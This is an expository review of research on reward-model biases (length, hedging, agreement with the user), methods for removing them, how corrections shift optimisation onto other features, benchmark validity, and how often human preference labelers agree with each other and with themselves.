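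All five reward models gave higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigned higher probability. This evidence is weaker, because the test doesn't hold quality fixed. The DeBERTa model is older than Qwen2.5 and can't have learned from its answers, so perhaps Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability to good text. Other features are easier to isolate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text to the features that reward models can favour.

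### Removing a bias from the network

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model's final layer computes the score from the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. The method assumes that a feature such as length corresponds to one direction in the space of possible states, and that longer answers lie further along it.

To find this direction, they averaged the states of the long correct solutions, averaged the states of the normal-length correct solutions to the same problems, and subtracted one average from the other. The problems and their correctness are the same in both groups, so these largely cancel, and what remains is mostly length. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is a vector p. If h is the state of a new answer, then p · h is its position along the direction, and the corrected state is

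h − (p · h) p

The final layer scores this corrected state in the usual way. If that layer is a plain weighted sum with weights w, then

corrected score = score − (p · h) × (w · p)

Here p · h is the answer's length as the network represents it, and w · p is how much the score changes with that length. w · p is positive in a reward model that favours long answers and negative in one that penalises them, so the same procedure can correct both.

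Suppose the state has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the score is twice the correctness number plus the length number. A short correct answer with the state (1, 0) scores 2, and a long wrong answer with the state (0, 2.5) scores 2.5. A long correct answer has the state (1, 2.5). Subtracting the short correct answer's state from it gives (0, 2.5), which is the direction of length. After that direction is removed, the short correct answer scores 2 and the long wrong answer scores 0.

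The real networks behaved much like this for length. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%, close to its accuracy on normal ones. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 84% to 47%, which showed that its preference for length had hidden a lack of mathematical ability. Only the Skywork Llama model barely changed.

The hedging correction also worked, and it uncovered information about whether the model could identify the correct answer. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model almost always scored a direct answer above a hedged one on a large set of exam questions, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. After the correction, it scored the direct answer higher 65% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it did not. But removing too much can destroy such information. When Fein and colleagues instead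 attached a stated confidence level to each answer, removing the full direction from this model cut the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13.

They then used the length correction in best-of-n sampling, with 64 responses per prompt. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. On open-ended prompts, an AI judge that adjusts for length preferred the responses chosen with the correction 51% to 54% of the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46% of the time for the Allen Institute's model.

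The same procedure largely failed for agreement with the user. On some questions, the reward model ranks the answers wrongly on its own, but a correct suggestion from the user helps it. In the Allen Institute's model, removing the agreement direction cut the rate at which such suggestions helped in mathematics from 96% to 28%, but raised the rate at which wrong suggestions did harm from 76% to 89%. In the Skywork Qwen 8B model, removing it cut the rate of harm on one collection of reasoning tasks from 37% to 16%, but also cut the rate of help from 57% to 17%.

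A fall in both rates, like Skywork's, is progress if the goal is a reward model that ignores suggestions altogether. Such a model would keep its original ranking, so both rates would be zero. It is difficult to remove the harm from mistaken suggestions while keeping the help from correct ones, because an answer that agrees with the user has the same relation to the user's message in both cases. The only difference is whether the user is right.

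Fein and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers on the internal states. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers separating long answers from normal ones scored 0.84 to 1.00, and removing one direction lowered this to 0.51 to 0.77. Classifiers separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal. No single direction clearly marks agreement as mistaken, so the method has nothing to remove.

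### When correcting one bias changes another

Several of the same researchers have since argued, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), that even a successful correction can backfire, because removing one bias from the reward tends to shift optimisation pressure onto another. They also argue that the usual tests can't detect this shift, because those tests use a fixed set of answers rather than answers from a policy trained on the corrected reward.

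They prove the second claim with an example in which three numbers describe each answer. Call them length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the starting model's answers, the three numbers follow normal distributions with an average of 0. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the ideal policy then raises the average of each feature by

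(sum of its covariances with every feature in the score) / β

where a feature's covariance with itself is its variance. Paying for length thus raises quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. When the developer removes length from the score, this effect disappears:

- change in average quality = −covariance(length, quality) / β
- change in average confidence = −covariance(length, confidence) / β

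With β = 1, the correction raises quality by 0.5 if the starting model's covariance between length and quality is −0.5, and lowers it by 0.5 if the covariance is +0.5. The same corrected reward model can therefore help one developer and harm another. A benchmark gives the same results in both cases because its answers are fixed and don't depend on the starting model.

The proof depends on the benchmark's answers differing from the starting model's. A developer who knows β and tests on the starting model's own answers can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to estimate the outcome before training. Lamparth and colleagues accept this but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces. Gans's third answer, which made up 2% of the output, is an example.

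The example gives less support to the idea that pressure moves from one bias to another, because the score rewards confidence exactly as much after the correction as before. Confidence changes only because length no longer raises or lowers it. In the case the paper classifies as harmful substitution, length and confidence covary positively, so the correction lowers confidence. The definition counts any change in an untargeted feature as redirection, even an improvement. Confidence would rise only if longer answers were less confident, which is plausible because hedging takes words.

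Lamparth and colleagues tested this possibility by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting a penalty for every token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and ran each four times.

| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
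| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty changed length as intended and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but the policy lost 15 points of accuracy on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy might have called the penalty a success. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed about the same as before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

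It is less clear whether this is substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A strong penalty could produce the same results by damaging the policy's ability to answer from memory. Accuracy under the strong penalty is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trained policy's reward came to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. They used one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts.

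A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had blamed the poster in every case. Replies that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for short answers could favour flattery. When the models gave only a verdict, however, their verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of their replies. In the training runs, the rate at which the policy dropped a correct answer under pushback did not change significantly.

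They have stronger evidence that a correction can pass its own test and still fail in use. Huang and colleagues (2025) had proposed estimating how reward rises with length over many answers and subtracting the trend. On 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But those figures pool answers to different prompts. Essay questions get longer answers than factual questions, and best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With the Allen Institute's reward model, the correction also lowered best-of-n accuracy in mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%.

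The projection method did better on the same test, reducing the correlation within prompts to 0.04. The comparison somewhat favours the projection method, because Lamparth and colleagues derived its direction from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompt, and did not tune Huang and colleagues' method for each reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two that the team retested. Papers on another twelve reported better policies but measured too few other features to rule out a new bias. Papers on the remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the policy improved. Most of the methods haven't been tested adequately for side effects, so the survey doesn't establish that they fail.

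### Where the biases come from

Researchers noticed the link between length and reward as soon as they applied RLHF to language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that part of people's preference for summaries from their trained model disappeared after adjusting for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, which first appeared in 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced the link to the preference data, where longer answers were over-represented among those labelers had chosen. They also found that rewarding length alone, without a reward model, could produce much of the benefit of RLHF.

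The imbalance in the labels is small. Findeis and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, estimated that always choosing the longer answer would match 57% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena. If two answers differed only in length, a Bradley–Terry model would convert this 57% into a score gap of 0.28. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then multiply the odds of the longer answer by 17. Labelers with a mild preference for length can therefore produce a policy that almost always writes long answers, even if they label without mistakes and the reward model is fitted correctly.

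Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, because they often contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, two methods of suppressing length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled failures on prompts where labelers favoured the longer answer. Sycophancy, too, likely comes in part from labelers' own preference for agreement.

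Other biases are present in the network before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to identify the values expressed by the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

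Christian and colleagues traced the differences back to the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words, first after instruction training and then before it. A difference in log probability can itself serve as a reward, because the formula for the ideal policy can be inverted to recover an answer's score, up to a constant, from how much more likely training made that answer. Rewards computed this way from the two language models showed the same biases. The biases also appeared when they trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The labels can't explain the differences between these reward models, so better labelers would not be enough to prevent them.

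A third source is information in the dataset that happens to predict the labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each comparison was present in 20 runs and absent from the rest. They then calculated

memorisation = average probability of the labeler's choice when trained on it − average probability when not trained on it

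A value near 0 means that training on the comparison made little difference, usually because the reward model could already predict the choice from other people's labels. A high value means that the model had to be trained on that specific comparison to predict the choice.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the best predictor of whether the reward model memorised a comparison was which model had written each answer. The reward model never received the names, but the models could be identified from their style. It learned to favour answers from certain models, which is correct on average. This failed when a labeler preferred the answer from the usually weaker model, so the reward model had to memorise those exceptions. The result fits the style correlations that Fein and colleagues measured. The cause is clearer here because both the labels and the model behind each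 answer are known.

The second dataset, Community, offers no such shortcut, because the same language model wrote all the answers in each comparison. Characteristics of the labelers mattered more there. The reward model predicted unseen choices much worse for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Their English and their topics were no different from other people's. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model was memorising a trait of this group. The group may also have wanted something different from an answer, which would be a disagreement that a single score can't represent.

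They also found that reward models memorised easy comparisons, where the labeler strongly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones, which they call a waste of capacity. Part of the effect on PRISM comes from the training method, which used the strength of preference directly. The pattern also appeared on Community, where training did not use preference strength this way.

### What accuracy benchmarks measure

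Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, covers areas such as safety, reasoning and chat. For most prompts it gives one good answer and three worse ones, and the reward model is correct if it scores the good answer highest. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa model scored 26% and the Skywork Llama model 89%, which put it at the top of the public ranking.

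The Skywork Llama model also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one on nearly three-quarters of the multiple-choice mathematics questions. After the hedging correction, hedged correct answers won 68% of these comparisons instead of 27%, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by only 0.1 points because the benchmark contains few pairs in which this bias decides the winner. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for stylistic biases more directly by including pairs in which the worse answer is longer or has more formatting.

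Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so two equally accurate reward models can produce quite different policies. For one Skywork model, the hedging correction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2 with almost no change in accuracy. With the same KL penalty coefficient β, training on the corrected scores would be roughly like training on the original ones with β nearly four times as large.

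Lamparth and colleagues collect most of the available evidence on whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. The most systematic evidence comes from Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of random error and optimised a policy against each, using the other reward models in turn as the gold model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Including more answers per prompt in the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. These reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, and accuracy may well be a weaker predictor of policy quality among reward models that differ in their biases.

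Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high scores on RewardBench 2 could still give poor results in reinforcement learning when the policy came from a different family of language models than the reward model.

Two smaller results show that a reward model's accuracy on preference tests can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it produces. Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies against four reward models, and the one with the highest score on the original RewardBench, 79.8%, produced the policy with the lowest average performance. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 73.6%. However, the policies' averages all lay within 1.2 points, and each came from a single run. Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model extra training that changed its accuracy on preference tests by at most one point, yet people rated the resulting policy as more useful, by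 57.8% to 50.9%.

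## Measurements of how often labelers agree

How accurately a reward model can predict people's choices depends on how often people agree. Measuring agreement takes at least two labels for the same comparison, and few public datasets have them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports one labeler per prompt in both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and PRISM. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions, so a second person rarely judges the same pair. Other datasets have varied labelers, but each labeler rates different answers, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

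### Published agreement rates

The early RLHF papers reported percent agreement. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between summaries. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 73% for the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data and 77% for a separate group. Bai and colleagues (2022) found about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

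Later figures come from more varied tasks. Labelers rated the helpfulness of one answer at a time for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) and compared two answers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). For the MultiPref dataset (2024), four people compared each pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been public only in combined form. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained experts with members of the public. *TaP* (2025) checked AI-generated preference labels against human ones. Labelers for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared two chains of reasoning, and those for *PairPref* (2026) marked every reply they found acceptable.

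| Source | Year | Task | Labelers compared | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Compare summaries | OpenAI researchers | 2 | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Rank answers | Labelers in the same group | Pairs from a ranking | 73% and 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Compare chatbot answers | Crowdworkers and researchers | 2 | About 63% |
| Yan and colleagues | 2024 | Compare answers (209 items) | Trained experts and outside labelers | 3 | 70% |
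| *HelpSteer2* | 2024 | Rate one answer | Crowdworkers | 5 | Weighted kappa 0.47, or 0.71 after filtering |
| HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences* | 2024 | Difference between two ratings | The same crowdworkers | Derived from 5-point ratings | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences* | 2024 | Compare answers | 189 online workers | 5 | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 2025 | Compare answers | Generalists and specialists | Graded scale | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
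| *TaP* | 2025 | Compare answers (300 items) | Labelers | 3 | Nearly 80% |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* | 2026 | Compare chains of reasoning (100 items) | Three labelers | 4 | All three agree on 70%; kappa 0.67–0.77 |
| *PairPref* | 2026 | Mark all acceptable replies (400 items) | Two labelers | Any set of replies | 62% |

These figures can't be ranked directly, because labelers are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. In the test on chains of reasoning, two labelers chose the same option about 78% of the time on average, close to the rate in *TaP*. An agreement rate of 78% corresponds to a kappa of 0.71 with four equally popular options, but only 0.56 with two.

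Kappa can also be misleading. In one check for *PairPref*, one labeler approved all 200 items and the other approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because one labeler approved everything, so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. The weighted kappas in the table penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

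Filtering labels can affect measured agreement more than any of this. HelpSteer2 collected up to five labels for each answer and kept the three that agreed most, which its supplier then reviewed. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71. The higher figure describes the cleaned data, not how often people agree. HelpSteer3's 0.89 is so high for open-ended requests that it probably also describes filtered labels.

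Agreement also depends on whether labelers rate items or compare them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that labelers' rankings matched the group's more closely when they compared items than when they rated them one at a time. Some raters gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and others 81% of the time. Turning HelpSteer2's ratings into preferences, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did, therefore probably adds some disagreement that comes from how raters use the scale.

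### The 209-item test

The measured rate of agreement between labelers can depend heavily on how ties are counted, as a test by Yan and colleagues shows. A group of trained experts and a group of outside labelers compared pairs of answers written by a model from the Chinese company Baichuan, and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The prompts covered general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, among other subjects. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On most of the rest, one group chose a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

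When the researchers considered only items with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts rose to 6.5%. One group must have called a tie on the remaining 16.5%. When both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time.

The researchers also asked an AI judge based on GPT-4, which agreed with the experts on 64% of items and with the outside labelers on 44%. The judge saw only 85 items, which the researchers had picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed on them, so its agreement with either group was bound to be low. In the paper's main text, the researchers nevertheless compare the 64% with the 70% and conclude that agreement drops with AI labels. The 64% can fairly be compared with the 44%, and the difference suggests that the judge tended to agree more with the experts.

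### What agreement implies for accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each labeler finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two labelers agree 73% of the time, each labeler's accuracy, a, is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would then score 84% against single labels, because the other 16% are wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time would score 77%, and one that scored 73% would be as accurate as a labeler. Using the majority of three labels would raise label accuracy from 84% to 93%.

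This calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that labelers all agree on 46% of them and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could be expected to predict more than 73% of their choices, because the random ones are unpredictable.

The range of possible ceilings can be worked out without assuming that right answers exist. For a given pair, let d be the more popular answer's lead, as a share of all labelers. If 84% prefer it and 16% prefer the other, d is 0.68. The best possible model picks the more popular answer every time. With two options and labelers drawn at random from one population,

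- agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2
- best possible accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. The ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84% if labelers agree 73% of the time, and between 77% and 87% if they agree 77% of the time.

When there is no shared right answer, the ceiling still limits how well a model can predict labels, but how close a model comes to it no longer measures how good the model is. Suppose 84% of people always want the short answer and 16% always want the long one. Agreement is again 73% and the ceiling 84%, but a model that reaches the ceiling fails the same 16% of people every time. A majority of three labels would favour the short answer in 93% of cases, which hides more of the minority's preference but doesn't make any label more correct.

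Mistakes that labelers share are also a problem, because they raise both the agreement rate and the ceiling.

### Why labelers split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined what labelers disagree about in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to real users' requests. Its labelers could call either answer slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers. The researchers treated a one-point difference between two ratings as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

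One study counted a pair of answers as divergent if labelers preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Divergent pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. These shares don't show that people have different tastes, because labelers' mistakes also cause disagreement. If four labelers each independently chose correctly 84% of the time, with no ties, they would disagree on about half of all pairs.

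The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The answers interpret the request differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
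| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

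Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The tests of reward models showed that labelers as a group tend to prefer longer answers, but individuals often want different amounts of detail. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer used 356 words and the other 53. Refusals are a much more common cause in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

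Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. The table partly supports this, since errors in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of the splits. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the labelers why they chose as they did. When two answers differ in length, a split could come from one labeler who always wants brevity and another who never does, or from two who hardly care and could each choose differently tomorrow.

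The classification depends on judgement. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas for the full set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. A share near 24% estimated from 50 to 100 pairs is also uncertain by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points either way.

### How reward models score split cases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model on each dataset, one on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every individual label. For new pairs, they recorded the average probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

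| Labelers' choices | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on split pairs as on pairs where nobody opposed the majority. Training on every label lowered their confidence but didn't help them tell the two kinds apart. A probability near 66% is reasonable for a pair that splits three to one, but it is a mistake to give about the same probability when nobody disagrees.

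A Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split by giving both answers the same score, so the formula doesn't force it to score them far apart when labelers disagree. The models were less confident about ties, perhaps because tied answers tend to be similar. Answers that divide people often differ in an obvious way, such as length, and a reward model that has learned to favour, for example, longer answers will give them very different scores.

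The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify pairs that split the labelers. They calculated how often a random split pair had a smaller gap than a random pair without a split, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 44% to 49% for their Bradley–Terry models. On MultiPref, it was 49% and 40% for two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't seem to solve the problem. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, at 55% to 65%.

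The standard models all had accuracies between 64% and 68% when tested against every labeler's choice. The kappas cannot show how close this is to the highest possible accuracy, which depends on how labelers' disagreements are distributed across pairs.

AI judges also usually named a winner when labelers disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of pairs where labelers disagreed and 73% of pairs where no labelers opposed each other. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When labelers disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

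Labeler disagreement can distort benchmarks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always rated the compliant answer higher. A model would therefore lose points for refusing requests that a substantial minority of users would want it to refuse.

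### Who disagrees with whom

PRISM is the best-known attempt to record who made each choice. It contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models, almost always in English. The typical participant had six conversations and made 19 comparisons. Each prompt has a single labeler, so PRISM can show that two groups favoured different models or kinds of answer, but not how often their members would agree on the same pair of answers.

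*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of demographic groups, called HUMAINE. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked with two anonymous models at once and chose the better one. Age made the most difference. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among UK participants aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those over 54.

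These are differences in rankings, which can exaggerate differences in opinion. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places. But that should affect every kind of group, so it doesn't easily explain why age stands out. Topics might explain it, since participants chose what to talk about, and older people may have asked about things that different models do well.

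In a much smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 participants preferred answers revised to reduce risks 66.8% of the time, with no significant differences by location, language or experience. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for differences in values instead. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers apiece. For most prompts, the researchers wrote or edited three of the answers so that two expressed opposite values and the third balanced them. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

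The average participant was close to the middle of both scales, but every country had substantial numbers of people in all four corners. So a developer can't remove the disagreement by training a separate model for each country. Some of the spread is noise, because each person's position is calculated from only about seven prompts per scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the positions of people who chose at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

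The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, a position that matched only 41% of participants. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers drawn from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed security. Labelers can't disagree about answers they aren't shown, so agreement rates depend on the answers as well as the labelers. A high rate may only mean that the answers were alike.

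Zhang, Milli and colleagues also built Community Alignment, a dataset in which people choose between four answers. For the first prompt of each conversation, a model wrote three answers together so that they would differ in values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinions differ on a single question. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a reward model poorly predicted the choices of less educated labelers in this dataset.

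### Error or difference of opinion

Developers should collect several labels for each pair and train on the majority's choice if labelers disagree because of error. But if labelers disagree because they want different things, this method discards what the minority wants, and collecting more labels makes that outcome more certain.

Error is the better explanation for disagreement where a right answer exists. A labeler who prefers a wrong solution to a mathematics problem has usually missed the mistake. In the test on chains of reasoning, three people chose from four options and gave identical labels for 70 of 100 items. They gave three different labels for only five. The AI judge's tendency to side with experts in the 209-item test also fits this explanation, though GPT-4 could share the experts' biases. Inattention adds further errors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models voters as a mixture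 of attentive users, who tend to favour the stronger model, and casual ones, who may choose at random. This is an assumption, but a plausible one for unpaid votes.

Differences of opinion explain other findings better than mistakes do. Random mistakes would not make older and younger people favour different models, and when labelers split over whether to refuse a request, it is hard to say that either side made an error. Training on the majority's label still produces a single score, and the Borda result showed that this score may not even follow the majority.

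Many splits may reflect neither. In the 209-item test, the two groups mostly disagreed about whether there was any difference. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to questions on which culture, religion or region might affect opinion. Three people judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three answers. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. A forced choice between those answers would have produced disagreement among people who were content with either.

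Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of coexisting cultural perspectives, and some of the participants' written reasons support this interpretation. But the 79% doesn't, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support.

Agreement rates alone can't distinguish lasting differences between labelers from individual labelers changing their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice only 68% of the time, which is no higher than many of the agreement rates between different people.

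Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to learn superficial features such as text format. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models tended to do this in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences. It reports better results from specifying in advance which preference each pair was meant to express. This removes the conflict from the training data, but the developer must still decide whose preference counts.

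## Measurements of whether labelers agree with themselves

Developers can only tell whether labelers who disagree hold lasting views or are wavering by asking them the same questions again, which they rarely do. A second label on an old comparison costs as much as a label on a new one, and standard training doesn't use it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels behind RLHF often don't reflect genuine preferences. They tested this on two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, because labelers rarely judge the same answer twice in more widely used datasets.

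Showing labelers some items twice could add little to the cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project that buys 10,000 labels at $0.50 each could add 500 repeats for $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, with at least 20 other items between the two showings so that people don't just remember their first choice. Even 20 repeats give a rough estimate, since a labeler who makes the same choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%.

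Different kinds of repetition detect different problems:

- **The same question on another day.** A changed choice means that the labeler had no settled view, made a mistake or had a change of mind.
- **The same question in other words.** A changed rating suggests that the labeler reacted to the wording.
- **The same two answers in the opposite order.** If the choice often changes, position is influencing it.
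- **Several questions about the same value.** Conflicting choices suggest that the labeler has no coherent position on it.

None of these tests detects a labeler who misreads the instructions the same way every time. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative" could pass all four.

### Answers without opinions

Psychologists and survey researchers have studied unstable answers for sixty years. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

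In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often construct a preference while answering a question, using whatever considerations come to mind. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and yet give the rejected option the higher rating. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore favour different answers from one trained on comparisons, even if the same labelers produced both datasets.

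A person's choices can also be stable without forming a ranking. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which the prize shrank slightly and the odds improved slightly at each step. Some of them preferred each gamble to the next one, but preferred the last gamble to the first. Repeating the questions would not reveal this inconsistency if they gave the same answers each time.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbot answers. Comparing two texts is more concrete than giving an opinion on public policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

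### What happens when people choose again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the most direct test with chatbot answers, a three-day repeat test that hid the ten participants' earlier choices from them. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. People who had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The test counted a later tie as a change, so participants may have reversed their preference in fewer than the remaining 32% of comparisons.

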